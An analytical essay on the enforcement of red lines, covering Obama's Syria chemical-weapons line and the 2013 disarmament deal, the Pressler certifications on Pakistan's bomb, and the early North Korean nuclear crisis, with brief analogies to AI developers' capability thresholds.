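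### The words of 20 August 2012

Obama drew the line at a press briefing, when a reporter asked whether he might use the US military, if only to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he replied that he had not ordered military engagement "at this point" and that such weapons must not fall into the wrong hands. His red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which "would change my calculus". When the reporter followed up, he spoke of "enormous consequences" for moving or using the weapons.

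Obama's wording leaves it unclear whether a small attack counted. "A whole bunch" implies that a smaller amount would be tolerated, but a minute later he mentioned use without specifying an amount. A ban on any use would have been as clear as Schelling's "no gas".

The red line also covered moving chemical weapons, although an army may have to move them to keep them from rebels. In September 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that Syria had moved some of its stock to secure it better, and the United States did nothing. When Obama repeated the warning in December, he mentioned only the use of chemical weapons. Obama addressed the line to both Assad and "other players on the ground".

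Obama didn't say which chemicals he meant. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical used to harm people, so it covers chlorine in a bomb but not chlorine used to treat water. But Syria had not joined the treaty in 2012, and Assad could reasonably have thought that Obama meant only military agents such as sarin and mustard gas.

The penalty was even vaguer, because by saying "change my calculus" Obama committed only to reconsidering. The question had been about the military, so listeners inferred a threat of force. Unlike in West Berlin, there was ample reason to doubt that any response would follow, because Obama had been resisting intervention. He later explained, in an address published by the White House, that "we cannot resolve someone else's civil war through force".

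### Small attacks before Ghouta

In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) give the fullest public list of chemical attacks in the war. They reviewed 498 reports and accepted 336, dated from 23 December 2012 to 7 April 2018. They attribute about 98 percent of these to the Syrian government and the rest to the Islamic State group.

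Thirty-three of the attacks came in the eight months before Ghouta, and government forces carried out all of them. The list identifies sarin in eight of them and gives no agent for 22. Only four have the highest confidence rating. Schneider and Lütkefend warn that reporting was haphazard in this period, when medical staff in rebel areas had little training in recognising chemical injuries.

That uncertainty made it easy for Obama to wait. After an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, on 19 March 2013, the Syrian government and the rebels blamed each other, and the government asked the UN to investigate. Arguments over access kept the inspectors out of the country until 18 August. In April 2013, the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. Obama said he still didn't know who had used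 it, when or how. His warning had set no standard of proof, so he could ask for more evidence.

On 13 June 2013 the White House announced that it now had high confidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. It estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people and said that President Obama's calculus had changed. The administration responded with military support for the rebels, which officials declined to describe. According to press reports, the first weapons from the CIA arrived around the beginning of September. Because Obama had never named a penalty, his administration could say that it had kept its word with this limited response.

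The sequence looks like salami tactics, but it is less clear that Assad was deliberately testing Obama. Schneider and Lütkefend attribute the attacks to the needs of the war, as part of a campaign to make life unbearable in rebel areas. Either way, by August 2013 his forces had been using chemical weapons for eight months with little penalty.

### Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Counts of the dead vary widely:

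- France could count 281 from videos, and thought a total of about 1,500 was possible.
- Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee said at least 350.
- Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported.
- The United States said 1,429, including at least 426 children.

These figures differ partly because some are minimum counts from particular places and others are estimates of the whole toll. Even the lowest figure was high enough that the amount of chemical weapons used was no longer in dispute.

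The UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate Khan al-Assal. They reached the suburbs within a week, took samples, and reported on 16 September that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. Their mandate didn't allow them to say who fired the rockets. Obama (2013), in *On The Use of Chemical Weapons by Syrian Government*, cited intelligence that Assad's forces had prepared for the attack, launched the rockets and acknowledged the attack afterwards. Russia blamed the rebels. The rockets were improvised, and Schneider and Lütkefend note that government forces used the same design many times before and after the attack, with explosive and chemical warheads.

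American destroyers were in range, and a strike seemed days away. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion that accepted military action in principle and promised another vote before British forces took part. Members repeatedly brought up the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to authorize it. A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 for a limited operation, but newspaper counts showed the House of Representatives leaning heavily against it.

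The penalty was still unclear at this stage. Secretary of State John Kerry, trying to reassure sceptics, promised an "unbelievably small" effort, which is unlikely to have frightened Assad much. Obama said that the world, not he, had set the red line when governments banned chemical weapons. They had banned them, but no treaty obliged the United States to bomb anyone who broke the ban.

### Exchanging the strike for the stockpile

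On 9 September a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that he wasn't about to. Russia took up the idea within hours and Syria welcomed it. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan.

Syria had to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, list its stock within a week and give everything up by mid-2014. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria missed several intermediate deadlines, but the last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, and specialists destroyed them on an American ship and at plants abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according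 to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

The deal traded the threatened penalty for Syria's promise to give up its chemical weapons. Nobody was punished for Ghouta, so the red line was not enforced. Such a trade can benefit both sides if the one making the threat values what it is offered more than the punishment. The target will give up a lot to avoid being hit, while carrying out a threat usually has drawbacks for the side that made it. Here, a strike would also have left most of the weapons where they were.

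It also turned a demand not to use weapons into a demand to surrender them. This was a move from deterrence to compellence, which requires deadlines and assurance, and the plan supplied both.

It is not obvious why Assad gave up so much to avoid a small strike that Congress might well have refused to authorise. He may have feared that the strike would grow, or that Russia would stop protecting him. Or he may have given up less than it seemed, because he kept some of the weapons and had a substitute for the rest.

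The way the bargain worked gave it three weaknesses. First, inspectors began from Syria's own list, so a false list could defeat the inspections. Second, the threat was strongest in September 2013, when ships were in place and the pictures from Ghouta were fresh, and nobody could easily recreate those conditions if cheating came to light later. The Security Council resolution backing the bargain provided for penalties for non-compliance, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto. Third, the bargain needed Assad's government to carry it out, which gave other governments a reason to deal with him while it lasted.

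An AI trigger could lead to a similar exchange. A developer whose model passed a capability threshold might offer stronger safeguards instead of the promised halt in training. The safeguards could be better than the halt, but the offer would have little value if outsiders couldn't verify that they existed.

### Chlorine

Schneider and Lütkefend's list has no attacks between 28 August and 23 December 2013, the months when the threat was most recent and inspectors were arriving. Attacks then resumed, and the list has 24 for April 2014, when Syria's chemical weapons were still being removed. Nearly all of those 24 used chlorine.

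The deal could not have taken away Syria's chlorine, which towns need to purify water. Chlorine is also cheap, and loading it into a weapon takes no special knowledge. Government forces at first packed gas cylinders into barrel bombs, and later fitted tail fins and small wheels to standard canisters and rolled them out of transport helicopters. Chlorine accounts for 89 percent of the chemical attacks in which the agent is known.

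A line against "chemical weapons" enforced by removing declared stocks was therefore incomplete. Chlorine attacks were also hard to verify, since many symptoms of chlorine poisoning have other causes. The line's wording was imprecise too. In May 2015, Obama said that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though using it as one could be prohibited.

Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin. Schneider and Lütkefend count 188 direct deaths from it in the whole war and more than 5,000 injuries. But the gas is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where families shelter from ordinary bombs. During a rebel offensive in Idlib province from March to June 2015, government forces made 58 chlorine attacks, and only three hit contested areas. Most hit towns behind the rebel lines, while the army badly needed its helicopters elsewhere. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude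 that the aim was to punish civilians until they fled or turned against the rebels, and that this worked. If so, a penalty would have had to outweigh a real military benefit to stop the attacks.

The response to chlorine attacks in Syria was mostly to investigate them. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. Russia vetoed sanctions in February 2017 and ended the team's mandate that November.

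### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Trump had been president for less than three months. Three days after the attack, without asking Congress, he ordered the launch of 59 cruise missiles at the air base that American officials said the aircraft had come from. The base was in use again within days.

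A year later, on 7 April 2018, two chlorine canisters hit residential buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town outside Damascus, and killed at least 43 people. Russia said the attack was staged. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the canisters. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme.

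The table gives the number of attacks by government forces in Schneider and Lütkefend's list before and after each response. It leaves out the attacks on the days of Ghouta and the 2017 strike.

| Response | Attacks in the year before | Attacks in the year after | Identified as sarin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and deal of 2013, counted from Ghouta | 33 | 52 | 8, then 0 |
| US strike of 7 April 2017 | 61 | 39 | 6, then 0 |
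| US, British and French strikes of 14 April 2018 | 39 | 0 by January 2019 | 0, then 0 |

The 2017 strike probably wasn't the reason attacks fell afterward. Of the 61 attacks in the year before the strike, 33 were in Aleppo province, where the rebels lost their last districts in Aleppo city in December 2016. Outside the province, attacks rose from 28 before the strike to 39 after it.

The record on sarin is more encouraging. After Ghouta, the list has one doubtful sarin attack in February 2015 and then none until December 2016. It has none after the 2017 strike, although the agent is unknown in 15 of the 39 attacks. Assad may have learned that sarin attacks led to missile strikes and chlorine attacks didn't. He may also have been running short of sarin.

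The 2018 strikes extended the penalty to chlorine, and the list of attacks ends there. This is the best evidence that force worked, but the war had also changed. Douma surrendered at about the time of the attack, so the government had no besieged suburbs left to break around the capital. A Russian-Turkish agreement postponed an offensive against Idlib that September. Chemical attacks may not have stopped completely, either. The United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack in May 2019 and didn't strike. GPPi's *data portal* had 349 confirmed attacks by May 2020, 13 more than the earlier list, though some of the 13 may be older attacks confirmed later.

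Neither strike targeted the helicopters used to drop chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend cite an estimate that only 10 to 15 of Syria's 51 transport helicopters of the relevant type still worked in July 2018, and recommend making the helicopter fleet a primary target. Attacking the fleet would also have hurt Assad's conventional bombing and drawn the United States further into the war.

### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

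The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. By May 2026 it had raised 26 issues about the declaration and resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 munitions and mentions sarin ingredients and hexamine, a stabiliser that had already linked government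 forces to the sarin used at Ghouta.

In June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production site, two storage sites and the hidden munitions. Its foreign minister described the changes at a press conference in Damascus (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). Destruction started in August. On 3 September the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that an OPCW team had verified the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs (RTHK, 2026). They were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, the state news agency reported (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

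Nobody yet knows how much of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile is left. The OPCW has reported that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, which is close to Obama's worry in 2012 about weapons reaching the wrong people. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which has made it harder to establish what was there. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

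### The two verdicts

Defenders of the 2013 deal say that the threat removed more weapons than bombing could have. Obama later told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that missiles could have hurt Assad but could not have eliminated the chemical weapons. This is persuasive, because bombing a store of nerve agent risks spreading it, and the strikes in 2017 and 2018 destroyed nothing comparable to 1,300 tonnes. No attack after Ghouta killed nearly as many people. Islamic State also overran much of Syria in 2014 and 2015, and the eight attacks that Schneider and Lütkefend attribute to the group might have been far worse if it had captured an army depot full of sarin ingredients.

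Critics answer that chemical attacks continued and that Syria lied about what it had. They often cite the figure that about 90 percent of the recorded attacks came after Ghouta. The figure is correct but somewhat misleading, because it compares the eight months before Ghouta with the four and a half years after it, and reporting improved over time. The rate was about four attacks a month before Ghouta and a little over five a month afterwards. Still, a red line against using chemical weapons can't have worked very well if the rate didn't fall. Critics also argue that the episode weakened American threats elsewhere, which is a separate dispute.

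The 2026 discoveries settle the argument about the declaration. Kerry's claim in July 2014 that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out was false. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors. Abdulghany calls the declaration "a deliberate fraud", and it is hard to see how a government could omit a production site by accident. The rockets also strengthen the case that Assad's forces carried out the Ghouta attack, though Russia's delegate at the Security Council objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

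The 1,300 tonnes were still removed, and the finds don't show that a strike in 2013 would have done better. Inspectors located the hidden munitions only after a change of government, with the new authorities' help and tens of thousands of pages of Syrian records. American planners in 2013 had neither the help nor the records, and probably would not have known where to aim.

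## Who decides that a line has been crossed, tested on Pakistan

Obama decided for himself whether Syria had crossed his line, and no law set when he had to decide. Congress gave the president less discretion over Pakistan in the 1980s. From 1985, he had to certify in writing every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb, or American aid would stop. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this five times, while some of their own officials reported that Pakistan was making bomb material. Papers declassified since then record much of the argument inside the government, which was more about what to do with the evidence than about whether it was reliable.

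### Afghanistan and the first warnings

Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had made no treaty promise to forgo a bomb, but it wanted American aid. President Jimmy Carter suspended that aid in 1979 after the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route through which the United States supplied the Afghan resistance. Papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that within weeks of the invasion, Carter's defense secretary told Chinese leaders that Washington would set the nuclear issue "aside for the time being".

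Reagan agreed to a much larger aid package in 1981. In July 1982 he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with intelligence that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia accepted the information in conversation but called it a "total fabrication" in his formal reply. Walters thought Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

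That December Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan would endanger the aid if it assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology for one, violated international safeguards, or reprocessed spent fuel (which yields plutonium) without inspection. In May 1984 American officials gave Pakistan's foreign minister an unsigned note stating that the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan did any of these things. The list omitted uranium enrichment at Kahuta.

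### The 5 percent letter

In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent. US agencies wanted that promise in writing, along with a warning of what would follow if Pakistan broke it, but they couldn't agree on how explicit the warning should be. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes the competing drafts. The Pentagon wanted to say that a breach would have "the gravest impact", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to say that aid would end.

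ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, took the matter to Reagan on 4 September. He argued that softer wording might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began stockpiling weapons. Adelman thought Zia would be wrong, because Congress would vote overwhelmingly to end it whatever the president preferred. He presented an exact threat as the way to keep the aid going.

Reagan's letter of 12 September began, "I appreciate the assurances you gave Ambassador Hinton," in a passage printed by The Express Tribune. It then said that enrichment above 5 percent "would be of the same significance" as acts such as unsafeguarded reprocessing, and would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship". It did not say that aid would end. Zia could have inferred that threat by reading the letter with the May note, which did say that reprocessing would end aid. But a government that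 has to combine two documents to find the penalty can reasonably wonder whether the sender means it. The draft talking points for Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, also mentioned no penalty and assured Zia that Washington was "fully committed" to the common effort in Afghanistan.

Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and would do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration, but he didn't mention the 5 percent limit. National Security Council staff were disappointed and wanted limits that outsiders could verify. Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, thought Zia's earlier promise was good enough. The White House notes on this exchange gave the limit as 3 percent, so the people discussing the red line had misremembered it. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would sell Pakistan 500 Sidewinder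 missiles.

By June 1986 Adelman was reporting that Pakistan had broken the pledge. His memorandum to the White House, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), recorded that Zia had denied the evidence when American officials confronted him and that Pakistan had kept producing highly enriched uranium afterwards. Adelman complained that the United States had done no more than "jawbone". In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 percent, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Zia laughed it off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

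This line was set at an exact number. No inspectors worked at Kahuta, but American intelligence was good enough for a senior diplomat to tell Zia in person that he had exceeded it. Imprecision and poor verification, which did so much damage in Syria, therefore explain little here. The stated penalty was vague, as it was in Syria, and nobody in Washington had to rule on whether the limit still held.

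### Three laws

Congress had passed three laws, each known by its sponsor's name, that could stop aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme even if Pakistan had not tested a nuclear device.

| Amendment | What stopped the aid | Who decided | How aid could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | Starting an enrichment programme for weapons, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The administration | From 1981, a presidential finding that aid to Pakistan was in the national interest |
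| Solarz, 1985 | Trying to obtain goods illegally from the United States that would contribute significantly to making a bomb | The president | A presidential finding that a cut-off would harm US security |
| Pressler, 1985 | The absence of a yearly certificate that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | The president | No waiver |

Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington amendment, which Pakistan's work at Kahuta continued to violate. In December 1981 Congress let the president waive the law for Pakistan until 30 September 1987. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, he only had to determine that aid was in the national interest, and did not have to make any claim about Pakistan's nuclear work. The expiry date was the main check on him. Congress let the waiver lapse for almost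 three months in 1987, which stopped new commitments of aid. Congress then extended it until April 1990, although Reagan had wanted six more years.

The Solarz amendment grew out of a smuggling case. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to buy 50 krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He was let off with deportation after a plea bargain. Representative Stephen Solarz then sponsored a law to stop aid if a recipient government or its agents broke American export rules to get bomb-related goods.

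The law was first tested in July 1987, when agents arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. ACDA officials quickly concluded that the law applied. Lawyers at the State and Justice departments wanted the president to be free to wait for the trial. Solarz objected that Congress had meant the president to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. Adelman worried that the lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law. Another congressman, James Leach, told a hearing that the law put the administration so much "on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". The jury convicted Pervez in December. On 15 January 1988 Reagan accepted that the law applied and waived it.

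Senator John Glenn and others wanted the administration to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its supporters in Congress got a weaker version, the Pressler amendment, sponsored by Senator Larry Pressler, which dropped the part about development. Glenn's wording would have been very hard to satisfy while Kahuta was running. Pressler's didn't mention enrichment, so Pakistan could keep breaking its 5 percent pledge without losing aid.

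The Pressler amendment was still the toughest of the three in one respect, because aid stopped if the president delayed. Each fiscal year he had to tell the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that Pakistan did not have a bomb, and the law gave him no way to admit that it had one and send aid anyway. Under the Solarz amendment, aid continued until the president found a violation, so he could protect it by putting off the finding.

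### What it meant to possess a bomb

The second of the two things the president had to certify was a forecast. Anyone who wanted to continue the aid could argue that Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb if it had good conventional weapons. Reagan and Bush made this argument in each of their five letters to Congress, in a passage that *Pakistan and the F-16's* (Pressler, 1995) reprints. Adelman thought Pakistan's progress undermined the argument, but nobody could show that Pakistan would have gone more slowly without the aid. The outcome therefore depended on the words "does not possess" in the first certification.

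A country might count as having a bomb when it has a finished device, when it has all the parts, or when it is able to make them. The choice of definition can shift the date by many years. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Fair argues that Pakistan was a covert nuclear power perhaps as early as 1979, while most scholars say 1990. Pressler himself objected to the narrowest definition, saying that Pakistan could own hundreds of bombs and claim to have none by leaving the last screw loose on each. He added that the United States had stored its own weapons as separate components in the 1950s.

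According to Adelman's memorandum, the Reagan administration counted a country as possessing a device if it had one fully assembled or had "all the elements" to assemble one in a short time, so it had not officially adopted the narrowest reading. By June 1986 Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. Adelman wrote that it wasn't clear to him what basis ACDA would have for a convincing certification that autumn.

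Even under this wider definition, a government could hold enough enriched uranium for several bombs and still lack one of the required elements. Uranium comes out of the centrifuges as a gas, and someone must turn it into metal and machine the metal into a core before a bomb can be assembled. The State Department's briefing book for a Pakistani visit in July 1986 estimated that Kahuta could supply several devices a year if it ran at capacity, but concluded that Pakistan did not possess one, a conclusion barely compatible with the estimate.

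The table sets each decision beside some of the evidence reported in the same year.

| Decision | Evidence reported that year |
|---|---|
| Certified 25 November 1985 | An intelligence source claimed that Pakistan had made a weapon in October. The Pentagon's intelligence agency reported this in December and was trying to confirm it. |
| Certified 27 October 1986 | Adelman reported enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. |
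| Certified 17 December 1987 | Armacost told Zia that enrichment had passed 90 percent. The jury convicted Pervez on the day of the certification. |
| Certified 18 November 1988 | The New York Times reported that officials believed Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for four to six bombs. |
| Certified 5 October 1989 | The CIA's director told a Senate committee that Pakistan was "clearly" developing a nuclear capability. |
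| Not certified, October 1990 | The CIA concluded that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores. |

A November 1986 newspaper report, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, quotes an administration official who had "serious concerns" and didn't want anyone to read the latest certificate as "implying any U.S. approval" of Pakistan's programme. Reagan's 1988 certificate, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, covered both conditions in a single sentence that followed the words of the law, as did Bush's 1989 certificate of the same title. Neither president explained what he took "possess" to mean, so a member of Congress who read only the certificate could not have told how close Pakistan was to failing the test.

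### The cost of an honest finding

The case against letting a president judge whether Pakistan had a bomb is that he had a conflict of interest. Finding that it did would have automatically ended the aid and damaged a war effort he cared about more than enforcing the line. He therefore had a strong reason to accept any reading of the evidence that avoided that finding, much as an AI developer might when judging its own model. He could do this without lying, by choosing the narrower definition, asking for more proof, or avoiding learning too much.

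There are signs of all three. The Wilson Center's collection describes officials' fear that they would be unable to certify if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme. In the spring of 1987 Richard Murphy, the assistant secretary of state for the region, warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". Murphy was worried about how much Pakistan could do before the administration had to acknowledge it publicly.

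The disagreements also followed the agencies' responsibilities fairly closely. ACDA had no Afghan policy to protect, and it kept finding violations. The State Department's leaders, who were negotiating with Moscow over Afghanistan, preferred to wait. The department's own intelligence bureau, which analysed evidence but didn't run the policy, agreed with ACDA on the facts, concluding in December 1987 that Pakistan's smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". This pattern suggests that the agencies' responsibilities may have influenced their judgments, but ACDA wasn't neutral either, because its job of opposing the spread of nuclear weapons gave it a reason to see breaches.

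Supporters of the aid replied that Afghanistan mattered more. The CIA judged in September 1985 that if Washington cut aid, Zia would give less help to the Afghan resistance, work harder on the bomb, and might even fall from power. State Department officials told Congress in July 1987 that the talks with Moscow were at a critical stage, and that Soviet leaders would have less reason to settle if they doubted America's ability to work with Pakistan. Murphy testified that public threats would reduce American influence over Pakistan's nuclear decisions. Carter's 1979 cut-off gave this view some support, since it hadn't stopped the work at Kahuta.

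Pressler answered that Pakistan had made its most important nuclear advances while American aid, some $5 billion of it, was at its height. This counts against the claim that the aid was restraining Pakistan, but it doesn't show that a cut-off would have worked better. It also doesn't answer the argument about Afghanistan, because a president could reasonably have decided that driving out the Soviet army was worth accepting a Pakistani bomb.

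But that argument justifies sending the aid without making a doubtful certification true. Reagan could have told Congress that Pakistan had all but built a bomb and that the United States should support it anyway. He did something close to this under the Solarz amendment, when he formally determined that Pakistan had sought the goods for a nuclear explosive device and then waived the penalty. The waiver let him admit the violation without losing the aid. The Pressler amendment had no waiver, so he could protect the aid only through the finding itself. Because Congress had left the president no discretion over the penalty, the pressure to keep sending aid fell on his judgment of the facts. A law with a waiver will often go unenforced, as Leach predicted, but it gives whoever judges the facts less reason to shade the evidence.

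Adelman's position was closer to the State Department's than his tone suggests. In June 1986 he wanted Reagan to tell Pakistan's visiting prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, that all action on military sales was on hold until the US government finished a review of Pakistan's enrichment. He expected Zia to "blink", partly because Zia already had some bomb-grade material and could accept a halt in production. But he admitted that if Zia refused, "we may well have to reverse ourselves", and that this would damage American credibility. He assumed nobody wanted to end the aid and harm the Afghan effort.

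So Adelman was recommending a bluff, though it began with a real suspension of sales. He thought it less risky than continuing to complain, which was teaching Zia that he could lie "with impunity". He may have been right about that, but if Zia had called the bluff, the result would have been worse than silence. Reagan would have shown openly that he valued the war above the red line, which Zia could previously only suspect. The State Department chose a milder approach and told Junejo that certification would be difficult without some quiet restraint. Junejo publicly reaffirmed the 5 percent limit, and Reagan certified in October.

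### Why certification stopped in 1990

Some had predicted that Washington would become stricter once the Afghan war no longer protected Pakistan. Norman Wulf, who took over from Adelman as acting head of ACDA, warned in December 1987 that without nuclear restraint the relationship was unlikely to survive the end of the war. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) predicted that the next president would look "much more closely" at the nuclear programme as the fighting wound down. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify.

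This looks like strong evidence that the consequences of the finding had been deciding the result, but the timing doesn't fit as neatly as it seems to. Bush certified in October 1989, eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, and some officials later said they had known then that Pakistan had probably crossed several of the earlier red lines. In March 1990 he made a further determination under the Symington waiver, as the U.S. Code records. If the Soviet presence had been the only reason for the aid, he should have stopped sooner.

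Pakistan's program had also advanced. In 1990 the CIA reported that Pakistan had taken "the final step toward possession" by machining uranium metal into bomb cores, according to Dawn's *A leaf from history*. Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, warned that Bush could not certify unless Pakistan melted the cores down. Even under the wider definition, the cores had arguably been the missing element, and once Pakistan had them, it was much harder to say that the country possessed no device.

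Both changes probably mattered. The cores removed the last reasonable argument for certifying, and the administration had less reason to look for another once the Soviet army had left. Nobody can know whether Reagan would have refused to certify if the same report had reached him in 1986, but it seems doubtful given how his administration treated the evidence it had.

The refusal held up 28 F-16 fighters, 17 of which Pakistan had paid for. Pressler credited the sanctions with making Pakistan stop producing highly enriched uranium, but he was defending his own law, and Pakistan carried out six nuclear tests in 1998. Bush did not want to keep deciding whether Pakistan had crossed the line. In April 1991 he asked Congress to drop the certification requirement and promised to treat nuclear proliferation as a priority even if no law required it. Congress kept the requirement through the decade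 but later allowed presidents to waive it indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.

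## Threats too costly to carry out, tested on North Korea

From 1993 onward, American presidents said that North Korea must not have nuclear weapons, sell them or be able to hit the United States with them. Stopping the nuclear programme by force meant risking a war within artillery range of Seoul, whereas George H. W. Bush could enforce the Pressler amendment by not signing a letter. North Korea went on to build and test nuclear weapons, as well as missiles with enough range to reach American cities, and the United States never attacked it.

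North Korea's nuclear programme began at Yongbyon, about 60 miles north of Pyongyang, with a small reactor and a plant for reprocessing the spent fuel to get plutonium, the main bomb material besides enriched uranium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted IAEA inspectors only in 1992. The inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than the few grams it admitted to. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal that June.

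| Step | What Washington or the Security Council had said | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 1994: unloads the Yongbyon reactor without inspectors | The US could not afford a nuclear North Korea | Proposed sanctions, planned a strike, then agreed a freeze in October |
| October 2002: the US accuses it of secretly enriching uranium | The 1994 deal committed it to work towards a ban on enrichment | The US and its partners stopped fuel oil deliveries |
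| January 2003: leaves the treaty, then reprocesses the fuel | The Council had urged it in 1993 not to leave | The Council took no action |
| 9 October 2006: first nuclear test | The Council had warned three days earlier that it would act | Sanctions, then an aid deal in 2007 |
| 25 May 2009: second test | President Obama had said in April that violations must be punished | A wider arms embargo and cargo inspections |
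| 12 February 2013: third test | The Council had promised "significant action" | Financial restrictions |
| 6 January and 9 September 2016: fourth and fifth tests | The Council had promised further measures | Limits on coal and other mineral exports |
| 4 and 28 July 2017: first intercontinental missile flights | President Trump had said it would not happen | A ban on coal, iron and seafood exports |
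| 3 September 2017: sixth test | Trump had threatened "fire and fury" if North Korea made more threats | A ban on textile exports and a cap on refined oil imports |

The Security Council mostly imposed the sanctions it had promised after North Korea's tests. Those threats were believable because its members could bear the consequences of carrying them out, but the sanctions were too weak to stop North Korea. A strike might have done more in the early years, but its likely consequences made the threat of one hard to believe.

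### The crisis of 1994

President Bill Clinton said in July 1993 that a North Korean nuclear capability was "not something we can afford to let happen", according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Berry 1995). Visiting the border between the Koreas that month, he warned that if North Korea developed and used nuclear weapons, it "would mean the end of their country as they know it." The second statement is more famous, but it threatened destruction only if North Korea used the weapons, and Clinton named no penalty for having them.

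North Korea may already have had nuclear weapons. In December 1993, American intelligence agencies told Clinton that it had probably built one or two bombs, using plutonium from fuel it had removed during a reactor shutdown in 1989. Earlier that year, the CIA's director had thought North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb but had not built one. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, denied having any. So from the start, the United States could not verify whether North Korea had crossed a red line at possession.

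In May 1994 North Korea began taking about 8,000 spent fuel rods out of the reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for about six bombs. Their age would also have helped inspectors work out how much fuel North Korea had removed in 1989. The IAEA warned that unloading them unsupervised would permanently damage its ability to check this.

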